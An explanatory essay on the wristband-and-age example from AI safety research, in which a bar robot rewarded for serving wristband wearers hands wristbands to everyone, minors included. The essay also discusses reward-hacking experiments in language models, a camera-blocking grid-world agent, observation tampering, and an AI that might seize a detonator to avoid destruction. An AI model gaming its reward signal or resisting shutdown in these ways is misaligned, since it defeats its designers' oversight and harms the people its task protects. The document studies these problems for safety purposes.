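# Learning a hidden variable from a marker the agent can change: the wristband-and-age example

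## The robot, the wristband and the attendee's age

The wristband-and-age example is a small decision problem from artificial intelligence research. A robot at a concert with a bar should serve alcohol only to adults. It cannot see how old anyone is, but it can see whether they are wearing a wristband that reads "18 AND OVER". Adults normally wear these and minors normally don't, so the wristband is a reasonable stand-in for age. However, the robot also hands out the wristbands, which complicates using them to judge age.

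A *hidden variable* is a fact that affects how well the robot has done its job but that the robot cannot observe directly. A *marker* is an observable sign that normally goes along with the hidden variable. In this example, the hidden variable is whether the attendee is an adult, and the marker is the wristband. Similarly, an exam grade is a marker of what a pupil knows. Markers do little harm while nobody with a stake in them can change them, but the robot behind the bar has a stake in the wristband and can change it.

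### Where the story comes from

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke tell the story in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (first version December 2017, latest version June 2018). They use it as their running example, introducing a method for controlling an artificial agent and then proving what the robot at the bar would do under it.

An agent is indifferent to an event, in their sense, when it has nothing to gain by making that event more or less likely. The idea predates the wristband example. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from a scenario in which people only partly understand an AI's motivations, and someone holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of defection. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because an AI that would rather go on existing can take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making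 the AI indifferent to the detonator, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

Armstrong and O'Rourke distinguish several aims a designer might have. One is an agent that acts as though some event could never happen. Another is an agent that switches from one goal to a different one without having prepared for the switch. The wristband example mainly illustrates a third aim, which is to let an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event. The robot's designers want the reward for a drink to depend on whether the customer wears a wristband, but they do not want the robot to produce wristbands for the sake of the reward. With the obvious reward, the robot gives a wristband to everybody. The paper offers remedies that appeal partly because a designer can apply them without fully understanding the reward.

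The concert bar example is useful because it is much smaller than the one about a room full of explosives. It has one attendee and two decisions, so a reader can check every possible course of events by hand.

### Agents, rewards and histories

The robot's problem belongs to reinforcement learning, which *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as the study of sequential decision problems, where earlier choices affect what comes later. The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, in this case the robot. Everything else, including the attendees and the human staff, is its environment. At each step the agent takes an action, the state of the environment may change, and a *reward function* gives what happened a numerical score. The theory does not require the robot to feel or want anything. The designers pick a reward function in the hope that high scores will go with the conduct they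 want.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent an action for every situation that could come up. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can score well one evening and badly another. The theory therefore ranks policies by *expected reward*, which is the average score over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a policy scores 1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3, its expected reward is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward.

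In the simplest version of this theory the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and a policy is a rule that takes it from states to actions. The robot does not have that luxury, since the attendee's age is part of the state. Its situation is one of *partial observability*. The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines as a decision process whose true state the agent cannot directly observe. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present action, whatever went before.)

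The agent has no direct access to the state, only to its *history*, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) points out that an optimal policy may need the complete history to select the next action, because a single observation may leave out a lot. *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments* accordingly defines a policy as a rule that depends on the whole past. Suppose the robot at the bar sees a customer wearing a wristband. If the robot put it there a minute ago based on a guess, the wristband is only as reliable as the guess. If the robot refused the customer a wristband and a member of staff then checked the customer's ID and supplied one, the customer is certainly an adult. The two customers look the same at the moment of serving, so the robot needs the history to tell them apart.

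An agent that knows the probabilities can summarize its history as a *belief state*, which gives a probability for each possible state of the hidden part of the world. The robot's belief state is one number, the probability that the attendee is an adult.

### One attendee, two decisions

The model follows a single attendee through five steps.

1. Chance settles the attendee's age. The attendee is an adult with probability 1/2 and a minor with probability 1/2, and stays so for the rest of the story.
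2. The robot observes whether the attendee looks adult. Looks match age with probability 2/3, for adults and minors alike.
3. The robot makes its first decision: it gives a wristband, withholds one, or asks for ID. Asking reveals the attendee's age, and the wristband then goes to adults only.
4. With probability 1/100 a human inspects the attendee's ID. If the robot's wristband decision was wrong, the human corrects it, by removing the wristband from a minor or putting one on an adult, and penalises the robot. This is the *human check*.
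5. The robot observes whether the attendee now has a wristband and whether a penalty has arrived. It then makes its second decision, to serve a drink or not.

In a crowd of 600 attendees with exactly the expected proportions, 300 are adults, of whom 200 look adult and 100 look young. The other 300 are minors, of whom 200 look young and 100 look adult. So 300 people look adult, and 200 of them are adults. Someone who looks adult is therefore an adult with probability 2/3, and by the same count someone who looks young is an adult with probability 1/3. If the robot guesses age from appearance, it does better than chance but is still wrong a third of the time.

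If the robot gives wristbands to the 300 attendees who look adult, it makes 100 mistakes. The human check catches one of these on average, so the chance of a penalty for any one of the 300 attendees is 1/300. If the robot instead withheld wristbands from the same 300, it would make 200 mistakes, and the chance would be 2/300. A penalty is therefore rare even for a robot that is usually wrong.

If the robot gives an attendee a wristband and no penalty follows, it cannot tell whether somebody checked the ID and approved or nobody checked. The absence of a penalty is still slight evidence that the attendee is an adult. In the crowd of 300, one minor on average has lost a wristband, which leaves 299 people, 200 of them adults. The robot's probability that the attendee is an adult therefore rises from 2/3 to 200/299, or from 66.7 to 66.9 percent. This follows the general rule for updating beliefs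 that *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* gives: take the old probability of each hidden state, allow for any change the action may have made to the state, multiply by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescale so that the results add up to 1. A penalty is much stronger evidence than its absence. If the robot gave a wristband and then sees a bare wrist and a penalty, the attendee is certainly a minor.

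From the robot's side, the story can unfold in 24 ways, because there are two possible appearances, three first decisions, two possible results for each decision, and then a drink or no drink. A policy has to cover all of these in advance. The robot has 144 deterministic policies to choose from, if we treat two policies as one when they differ only in situations that neither would ever reach.

### Two rewards that usually agree

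Armstrong and O'Rourke use *indicator variables* to write a reward exactly, expressing its conditions as arithmetic. The indicator of an event equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. I(drink) is the indicator for the robot serving a drink, I(wristband) is the indicator for the attendee having a wristband at the time of serving, and so on.

The robot's reward has two parts. The first covers how the robot hands out wristbands and consists only of deductions, 1 for a penalty and 1 for asking for ID.

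> −I(penalty) − I(ID request)

Asking for ID and making a wrong wristband decision both carry a penalty of 1 point. The robot incurs the first penalty every time it asks, but it incurs the second only when a human checks, so the expected penalty for a wrong decision is 1/100 of a point. A robot that asks an adult for ID and then earns a point for the drink breaks even, which makes the honest way of finding out someone's age unattractive.

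The second part concerns the drink. The robot gains 1 for serving someone who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone who doesn't. If it serves nobody, this part is 0.

> I(drink) × [I(wristband) − I(no wristband)]

The sum of the two parts is the *marker reward*. The *age reward* keeps the same costs and changes only the part about the drink, where actual adulthood takes the place of the wristband:

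> I(drink) × [I(adult) − I(minor)] − I(penalty) − I(ID request)

The age reward represents what the designers wanted. The table shows the value of each of the two rewards for a served drink, before any deductions.

| Customer | Marker reward | Age reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adult with a wristband | 1 | 1 |
| Adult without a wristband | −1 | 1 |
| Minor with a wristband | 1 | −1 |
| Minor without a wristband | −1 | −1 |

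The two rewards differ in the middle rows, where an adult has no wristband or a minor has one. At a concert where every adult had a wristband and no minor did, the two rewards would be the same function, and the designers would lose nothing by choosing the one that is easier to apply.

The marker reward is much easier to apply. When the robot serves a drink, anyone nearby can see whether the customer has a wristband and work out the score. The age reward depends on whether the customer is an adult, which nobody at the bar has established except in the rare case of a check. An agent that cannot see the state can still use the average reward over the possible states, given its history. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) calls this the history reward function and observes that, from the agent's perspective, it is the reward function of the problem.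 If the robot assigns probability p to the customer being an adult, the expected age reward for a drink is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. For the adult-looking customer with an unchallenged wristband, p is 200/299, so this is about 0.34, while the marker reward for the same drink is 1.

The same contrast appears in the indicators. By the time the robot decides about the drink, I(wristband) is 0 or 1, and the robot can see which by looking at the attendee's wrist. I(adult) is also 0 or 1, but the robot doesn't know which and can only use a probability, so Armstrong and O'Rourke let their indicators take values between 0 and 1. Before the robot makes its first decision, I(wristband) also has only an expected value, which depends on the policy the robot will follow.

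### A planner with a reward that people wrote

The robot knows from the outset how the concert works, so it has little to learn. It observes one attendee's face and wrist, and perhaps a penalty, and updates a single probability. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) describes the POMDP approach as a way to find good control strategies "given a complete model of the environment", and the robot has such a model. It knows that half the attendees are adults, that looks mislead a third of the time, and that a human checks one attendee in a hundred. The robot is a planner because it computes the policy with the highest expected reward and carries it out. The usual reinforcement learner, as *Causal Reinforcement Learning* notes, lacks complete knowledge of both the reward function and how its actions change the state, and must learn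 about them from experience.

Neither ignorance nor confusion about what wristbands mean can explain the robot's behaviour, because it can correctly calculate how likely a customer with a wristband is to be a minor. Its designers based the marker reward on the wristband and left out age, so this probability doesn't affect whom the robot chooses to serve.

Another robot might learn its reward by watching human bartenders and inferring from their choices what a drink is worth and to whom. It could arrive at either the age reward or the marker reward. At a well-run bar, nearly every adult has a wristband and nearly every minor has none, so the robot would see very little evidence to distinguish the two.

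## Why the robot gives everyone a wristband

The marker reward is the sum of a wristband part, which consists of the deductions for penalties and ID requests, and a drink part. In Proposition 6, Armstrong and O'Rourke work out what the robot does if it maximises each part alone or the sum. With the wristband part alone, it gives wristbands to the attendees who look adult and never asks for ID. With the drink part alone, it serves a customer if and only if the customer has a wristband. Both are reasonable policies for a bar. With the sum, it gives everybody a wristband and then serves a drink to everybody who still has a wristband.

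### Each part alone

If an attendee looks adult, the robot's expected penalty is 1/300 of a point for giving a wristband and 2/300 for withholding it. If the attendee looks young, the two penalties are reversed. Asking for ID loses a full point either way, so the robot does best by going on appearances. This gains it only 1/300 of a point per attendee, but nothing in the wristband part offsets that gain.

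The result for the drink part applies only to the bar. Suppose the robot maximised the drink part alone but also worked at the entrance. It would give everyone a wristband, because that would score 0.995 per attendee, while going by appearance would score 0.5. The drink part leads to good conduct only if the robot cannot influence who gets a wristband. The wristband part gives the robot a reason to be more careful at the entrance, but that reason is worth 1/300 of a point, compared with a whole point for a drink.

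### Counting drinks and penalties

In the same crowd of 600 attendees, a robot following the appearance policy gives wristbands to the 300 people who look adult. In two human checks, a minor loses a wristband and an adult who looks young gets one. That leaves 300 people with wristbands at the bar, so the robot serves 300 drinks and, after two penalties, scores 298 points.

Under the wristbands-for-all policy, the robot gives out 600 wristbands. Human checks remove three of them from minors, with a penalty each time. The robot serves the other 597 people and ends up with 594 points. Per attendee, the expected marker rewards are:

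> Appearance policy: 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300 ≈ 0.50
>
> Wristbands for all: 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100 = 0.99

The robot incurs one more penalty and sells 297 more drinks when it switches from the first policy to the second. No mixture of the two does better, since the robot can consider each kind of attendee separately. For someone who looks young, giving a wristband is worth 296/300 of a point, withholding one is worth 0, and asking for ID is worth −2/3. Withholding is worth 0 because, in the rare case where the person is an adult and a human then supplies the wristband, the robot gains a point at the bar but loses it in penalties.

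Armstrong and O'Rourke do not score these policies on the age reward, but their scores can be calculated from the same counts. The appearance policy serves 201 adults and 99 minors and incurs two penalties, for a total of 100 points, or 1/6 per attendee. The wristbands-for-all policy serves 300 adults and 297 minors and incurs three penalties, for a total of 0.

| | Appearance policy | Wristbands for all |
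|---|---|---|
| Drinks served to adults, per 600 attendees | 201 | 300 |
| Drinks served to minors, per 600 attendees | 99 | 297 |
| Share of drinks going to minors | 33% | 49.7% |
| Marker reward per attendee | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Age reward per attendee | 1/6 | 0 |

The exact zero occurs only because the penalty is worth one drink. Serving the three minors whom humans catch would have lost the designers three points, and the penalties lose them three points instead. The share of drinks going to minors is more informative. It is 49.7 percent, and half the crowd are minors, so the wristbands do almost nothing to keep alcohol from them.

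One of several definitions of this kind of reversal comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), in which Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The appearance policy and the wristbands-for-all policy are such a pair. But almost every stand-in for a true reward is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose among all policies, including randomised ones, any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant. The bar example is a worse case because the reversal involves the policy the robot will choose.

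*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a stricter test for hacking, which starts from a base policy that represents ordinary conduct. Hacking occurs when the stand-in correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the stand-in brings less true reward than the base policy did. If we take the appearance policy as the base, the marker reward and the age reward have a correlation of about 0.25 across attendees, and optimising the marker reward lowers the age reward from 1/6 to 0, so the robot's behaviour counts as hacking under this test too.

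### What an ID check is worth

The robot loses a point for asking for ID, but it would not ask even without this penalty. If an attendee looks adult, giving a wristband straight away is worth 298/300 of a point. If the robot asks for ID instead, it can sell a drink only when the attendee turns out to be an adult, which is worth 2/3 of a point. Asking therefore loses it 0.33 points even without the penalty. If the attendee looks young, the two values are 296/300 and 1/3, so asking loses it 0.65 points. To make the robot willing to ask, the designers would have to reward asking by these amounts instead of penalizing it.

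This seems to contradict the standard principle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke use in another proof, that extra information never has negative value to an agent that updates its probabilities correctly. Such an agent can always ignore what it has learned. But an ID check at the entrance both informs the robot and determines whether the person gets a wristband, because a minor who has shown ID does not get one.

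We can separate the two effects by imagining that the robot glimpses the attendee's ID and remains free to do as it likes. The robot gives an adult a wristband. It also gives one to a minor, because the wristband is still worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, against 0 for withholding it. The glimpse never changes the robot's decision, so it has no value. The whole loss from an ID check therefore comes from losing control of the wristband.

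*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) names these two quantities. A variable has *value of information* if the decision-maker would do better by observing it before deciding, and *value of control* if the decision-maker would do better by setting it. For the robot at the bar, the attendee's age has no value of information. The wristband has value of control, because the robot would sell three more drinks if it could put back the three wristbands that humans removed.

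Under the age reward, checking an attendee's ID would be worth 1/3 of a point if asking carried no penalty, whether the attendee looks adult or young. Asking actually subtracts 1 point, so a robot with the age reward would not ask either, but its reason would be that the penalty is larger than the benefit.

### Would stricter policing help?

Since a penalty for a wrong wristband is so rare, the designers might try checking more people or raising the penalty. Armstrong and O'Rourke keep both fixed, but their model is small enough to work out what would happen. Let c be the chance of a human check, and let P be the size of the penalty, measured in drinks. For an attendee who looks young, the robot's choices at the entrance have these values:

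> Give a wristband: 1 − (2/3) × c × (1 + P)
>
> Withhold it: (1/3) × c × (1 − P)
>
> Ask for ID: 1/3 − 1 = −2/3

In the first line, two in three of these attendees are minors, and a check on a minor with a wristband makes the robot lose the drink and incur the penalty.

If the penalty stays at 1, then at any checking rate c, withholding is worth 0 and giving is worth 1 − (4/3)c. The robot stops giving wristbands to young-looking attendees only when humans check more than three attendees in four. At that point, humans are inspecting 450 IDs in a crowd of 600, and most of the benefit comes from the inspections themselves. Minors would still get 25 of the 300 drinks, because the robot would keep giving wristbands to minors who look adult.

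If the checks stay at 1 percent, the robot doesn't change its behaviour until the penalty exceeds 249 drinks, when it starts asking young-looking attendees for ID. It never adopts the appearance policy, because a third of the young-looking attendees are adults, and with penalties this large, the risk of turning them away by mistake makes withholding worse than asking. At a penalty of 249, withholding is worth about −0.83 and asking is worth −2/3. The robot keeps giving wristbands to everyone who looks adult until the penalty exceeds 399, and above that it asks everybody for ID.

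Part of the trouble is that the designers deduct a point for each ID request, presumably to spare customers some bother. This discourages the only action at the entrance that reliably keeps minors from getting wristbands. Without the deduction, a penalty above 99 would make the robot ask everyone for ID. A robot that could tell ages at a glance would also need a penalty above 99 before it refused wristbands to minors. With the deduction, the penalty must be above 249 for the robot to check any IDs and above 399 for it to check everyone's.

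So deterrence can work, but it needs either many inspections or a very large fine. To set the fine, the designers also have to know roughly how often humans catch mistakes. If they believed the checks reached 2 percent of attendees when the true rate was 1 percent, they would calculate a threshold of 124 for the first ID checks. They would then think a fine of 150 was large enough, but it would not change the robot's behavior.

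### Where the two rewards meet

Everitt and colleagues provide a general way to see what goes wrong. They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their terms, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing it is a way to get reward. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward. Their theorem covers a single decision, so we first have to fix the bar's rule as serving whoever has a wristband. The path then runs from the decision at the entrance, through the wristband, to the reward for the drink. The diagram cannot show how strong the incentive is, so we needed the counting above.

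The robot gives everyone a wristband because it counts future drinks when handing out wristbands. Each reward would be sensible if a different robot earned it, but when one robot earns their sum, its earlier actions can set the condition a later reward depends on.

Training on a sum of rewards can also go wrong without any such path. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Over five training steps the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the model turned to short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove, for a model with a single decision, that training drifts this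 way whenever the secondary reward is easier to obtain and the rule for combining the rewards treats them alike. They remedy this by giving extra credit for the secondary reward only when the model has earned the primary one.

In those cases, however, a short answer really is short, so the secondary reward still measures the same thing. The robot at the bar changes what its drink reward measures. The remedy would also do little in the robot's case. If the designers rewarded drinks only when no penalty had arrived, the robot could give everyone a wristband and still be rewarded for all 597 drinks.

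### Why better planning does not help

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high score. The robot's treatment of minors fits this description. Giving a minor a wristband earns nothing by itself, and serving a drink to a minor without a wristband loses a point, but giving a minor the wristband and then the drink earns a point.

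One of their experiments is structured much like the bar. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and then for the number of tests its program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues also trained the model on the same rewards but optimised each step only for its own reward. This version scored lower on the training reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

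A robot that planned only one step ahead would likewise ignore the drinks while it stood at the entrance. It would follow the appearance policy, earning 0.50 instead of a possible 0.99, and the designers would be better off. This depends on the occasional human check. Without checks, the robot would face no penalty at the entrance for either giving or withholding a wristband, so it would have no reason to pick the right people.

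Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues rules out poor learning as the explanation. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for each block it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes one of the two blocks in front of the camera, it can score with both. The researchers computed the agent's policy by value iteration, a standard method for calculating the best course of action, and varied how far ahead the agent looked. The agent became more likely to block the camera as it looked further ahead.

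A similar change occurs if the robot at the bar improves its policy in stages. Suppose it first withholds wristbands from everyone and serves only the few people who got one from a human. It scores 0 on both rewards. When it starts judging people by their appearance, the marker reward rises to 0.50 and the age reward to 1/6. When it discovers that it can give everyone a wristband, the marker reward rises to 0.99 and the age reward falls back to 0. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in trained systems, where the true reward rises with its stand-in for a while and then collapses. Designers who tested the robot at the middle stage would see both rewards rising and have good reason to let it keep improving its policy.

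## What a wristband says about age, and why putting one on does not change it

How likely a customer at the bar with a wristband is to be an adult depends on how the bar issues its wristbands. If the robot puts a wristband on someone, that person is just as likely to be an adult as they were before, because wearing a wristband does not change a person's age.

### Seeing a wristband and putting one on

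In a causal graph of the bar, with arrows again running from causes to effects, two routes lead from an attendee's age to the wristband:

> age → ID result → wristband
>
> age → looks → robot's choice → wristband

If anyone inspects the attendee's ID, the result overrides the robot's guess. No arrow runs from the wristband back to age.

*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, takes its definition of an *intervention* from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and an element of chance. To intervene on a variable, written do(X = x), we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations alone. P(adult | wristband) is the proportion of adults among the people we find wearing wristbands, while P(adult | do(wristband)) is the proportion of adults if we glue a wristband to everybody's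 wrist. The second is 1/2, the same as in the whole crowd. If we glue wristbands only to people who look adult, the proportion of adults among them is still 2/3.

The first probability changes with the way the bar issues wristbands. These are the figures for the usual crowd of 600, half of them adults:

| How the robot issues wristbands | Adults with one | Minors with one | P(adult given a wristband) | P(adult given a bare wrist) |
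|---|---|---|---|---|
| After checking every ID | 300 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Appearance policy | 201 | 99 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Wristbands for all | 300 | 297 | 0.503 | 0 |

Under the appearance policy, a wristband is about as informative as a glance at the customer's face, because it was given on the basis of one. A bartender who can already see the face learns almost nothing more from the wrist. Under wristbands for all, a bare wrist proves that someone is a minor, but only three people in the crowd have one. A wristband raises the probability of adulthood only from 0.5 to 0.503, and this rise comes from the humans who check IDs. Because of them, the attendee's real age still determines whether they end up with a wristband in one case in a hundred, so the robot's act of giving a wristband is not quite the same as gluing one on.

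### Riggable and unriggable events

Armstrong and O'Rourke have a pair of terms for the difference between the wristband and age. Take any event X and any history h. If we also fix the policy that the robot will follow from then on, X has an expected value, which is the probability that it happens. The event is *unriggable* if this expected value is the same for every policy, whatever the history:

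> E[I(X) | h, π] = E[I(X) | h, π′] for all histories h and all policies π and π′

Otherwise it is *riggable*. The term is neutral. Whether a customer gets a drink is also riggable, and a robot bartender must be able to affect that to do its job.

The wristband is riggable and adulthood is unriggable. We can check this for an attendee who looks adult. The robot initially believes with probability 2/3 that this person is an adult, then makes its first decision.

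| First decision | What the robot may observe, and its belief afterwards | Expected belief in adulthood | Expected wristband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | Wristband (probability 299/300): belief 200/299. Bare wrist and penalty (1/300): belief 0 | 2/3 | 299/300 |
| Withhold it | Bare wrist (298/300): belief 198/298. Wristband and penalty (2/300): belief 1 | 2/3 | 2/300 |
| Ask for ID | Wristband (2/3): belief 1. Bare wrist (1/3): belief 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

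In the first row, the expected belief is 299/300 × 200/299 + 1/300 × 0, which is 200/300. The other rows give the same result. Of 300 attendees who look adult, 200 are adults. Each decision splits the 300 into groups by what the robot observes next, and the robot's belief for each group equals that group's proportion of adults. The groups always contain 200 adults in total, so the average belief is 200/300.

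This is an instance of a general rule sometimes called the conservation of expected evidence. If an agent updates its probabilities correctly, the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, equals its current belief. The sum of P(o) × P(adult | o) over all observations o is the sum of P(adult and o), which is P(adult). The rule applies separately to each possible action. To conclude that all three decisions give the same average, we also need the causal graph, in which no arrow leads from the robot's decision to age.

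The robot's decision affects how much it learns. Asking for ID moves its belief that the customer is an adult to 0 or 1, while giving a wristband usually moves it by a fifth of a percentage point. But the robot cannot choose a decision that will, on average, make it more confident that the customer is an adult.

### Beliefs learned from other people's wristbands

All of this assumes that the robot uses the right probabilities for wristbands it has issued itself. Suppose it instead learned its beliefs at another concert, where staff checked every ID and gave wristbands to all the adults and none of the minors. If the robot applies this rule to its own wristbands, its belief that an attendee is an adult is 1 if they have a wristband and 0 otherwise. It can then raise its confidence that someone is an adult by putting a wristband on them. For the adult-looking attendee, its expected belief is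 299/300 if it gives a wristband, 2/300 if it withholds one and 2/3 if it asks for ID (the last column of the table).

Under the age reward, a drink has an expected reward of 2p − 1, where p is the probability the robot assigns to the customer being an adult. If p is always 1 with a wristband and 0 without, the expected reward is 1 or −1, the same as under the marker reward. So even if the designers specified the age reward, the robot would still give everyone a wristband.

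*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* separates three ways an agent can go wrong about causes. The agent may have learned a wrong causal picture. It may have learned a correct one that has since gone out of date. Or it may have failed to account for the effect of its own actions, without which the picture would still be accurate. The robot makes this third mistake, since wristbands at the new bar would be good evidence of age if the old staff were handing them out.

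Whether experience would correct the robot depends on what it observes. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes agents who act on a mistaken causal model and then update it. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, people breed cobras to collect it, and he learns from the growing number of snakes that he was wrong. In another, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual every morning so that the sun will rise. The sun does rise, so the tribe never sees anything that conflicts with its belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the agent's beliefs lead to an action whose results fit those beliefs.

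The robot is in effect using a model in which wristbands turn people into adults. As long as humans check IDs, it will see three minors in a crowd of 600 lose the wristbands it gave them, which should be impossible under its model. Like the governor, it then has reason to revise. If the humans stopped checking, nothing it saw would contradict the model. Even contradictory evidence may not be enough, since Halpern and colleagues find that an agent can keep revising its causal beliefs forever without arriving at the right ones.

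The collapse of a correlation under this kind of pressure is a case of Goodhart's law, originally a remark about economic policy: statistical regularities tend to break down when somebody tries to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In *causal Goodhart*, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, the relationship between the stand-in and the goal is not causal, so intervening on one may not change the other. In the bar example, "not causal" applies only in the direction from wristband to age, because age does affect who gets a wristband when somebody checks IDs.

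The correlation may also come from a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model trained to score written answers. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, the scoring model may learn to reward length, and picking the highest-scoring answers then yields longer ones that are no better.

It is less clear which of the four names fits the robot. Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* presents a small problem in which an agent can alter a variable that otherwise predicts its reward, and classifies it as causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the adversarial label for cases in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy, as the robot at the bar does. The label matters less than the absence of a causal arrow from wristband to age. Because that arrow is missing,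 extra wristbands would be useless to the designers even if they had handed them out themselves, with no robot working against them.

### Reasons to influence a variable

An agent's causal diagram can show that the agent has no reason to influence a variable. An instrumental control incentive on a variable requires a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward. No path leads from the robot's decisions to age, so the robot has no such incentive on age under either reward.

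The robot would still gain from controlling age. Under the age reward, its best policy earns 1/6 of a point per attendee, and it would earn a full point per attendee if it could make everybody an adult. Age therefore has value of control, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) distinguishes from an incentive the agent can act on. The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Like age, the user's original opinions affect the reward, here through clicks, but the system cannot change them. The opinions the user forms after reading the posts are like the wristband, because the system can change them. It may gain by doing so, for example by stirring up strong emotions that make clicks easier to predict.

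Under the age reward, the robot can still hand out wristbands, but handing one out as a decoration would gain it nothing at the bar. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule that explains why. If every path from an observation to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative about something else. The wristband affects the age reward for a drink only by helping the robot decide whether to serve. The robot might therefore have an incentive to make wristbands more informative about who is an adult, and the designers would welcome that incentive.

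The marker reward has a different diagram, with an arrow straight from the wristband to the reward. Everitt and colleagues study this arrangement as *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function). The designers rely on the reward function's input having a certain relationship to the facts they care about, and the agent tampers with the input if it pushes that relationship outside the intended range. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination and stops driving.

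They also built a small grid world to show the problem. An agent should push diamonds into a goal area, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear there in its latest observation. It can see four squares at a time. If it steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in one of the four, like a picture taped to a camera lens, and stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the highest reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to move any real diamonds.

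The bar is a more awkward case than the taped lens because giving out wristbands is part of the robot's job. The overall relationship between wristbands and age goes outside the intended range, though no single wristband counts as tampering. The designers would have to state that range in advance to say exactly when the robot left it. The robot also has less reason to avoid tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent may lose information it needs if it fakes observations it shares with its reward function. But a robot with the marker reward has no use for information about age, so it loses nothing by making wristbands uninformative.

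### Rewards for things the agent never observes

If the wristband is a bad thing to reward, the designers might want to reward adulthood itself. This could work even if the robot cannot see a customer's age, because Bill Hibbard showed that an agent can pursue something it does not observe. He was responding to a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its own observations with any others it likes. They argued that an agent that gets its reward through its observations will use the box.

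Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent should first learn a model of its environment and then compute its utility from the state of that model, including the parts it cannot observe. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them and only infers that they are resting in the kitchen, but he cares about their actual state.

His main example has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, except that one time in a hundred the result is reversed. The agent has two displays, which normally show s and v. It never sees r, but it scores 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. The agent can also use a switch to make the displays show whatever it wants.

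The agent can work out that r exists. Left alone, the displays run through a cycle seven patterns long, but two true-or-false displays can show only four different combinations, so something else must store the position in the cycle. If the agent turns on the fake display for a few steps and then turns it off, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway. The hidden variables therefore carry on as before while the fake display is on.

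Hibbard proves that an agent with this model and this utility never turns the switch on. Faking the displays does not change r, and it deprives the agent of the observations it uses to guess r. Because s occasionally takes the wrong value, the guesses get worse the longer the agent goes without observations. In a fully predictable environment, the agent would lose this reason to leave the switch off once it had learned the rules, since it would no longer need observations.

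The result assumes that the designers can specify what the agent should care about before they know what its model will look like, which would be harder outside the example. Hibbard's description, "the environment variable that is not observed", works because exactly one variable fits it. If the designers of the bar robot wrote "whether the attendee is an adult", that description would have to match the age variable in the robot's model and not the wristband variable.

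Everitt and colleagues discuss the same proposal under the name of *belief-based rewards*. The reward function takes the agent's belief state as its input, and the agent uses observations only to keep its beliefs accurate. The age reward at the bar is an example, since the robot computes it from its belief about the customer. One of their conditions is that the reward function must interpret the belief state correctly, which can fail if the agent changes how it encodes its beliefs. If the number that used to mean "probably an adult" came to mean "probably a minor", the robot would serve minors and refuse adults. Another condition is that the agent's history must contain enough information about the hidden fact, so somebody at the bar sometimes has to look at an ID.

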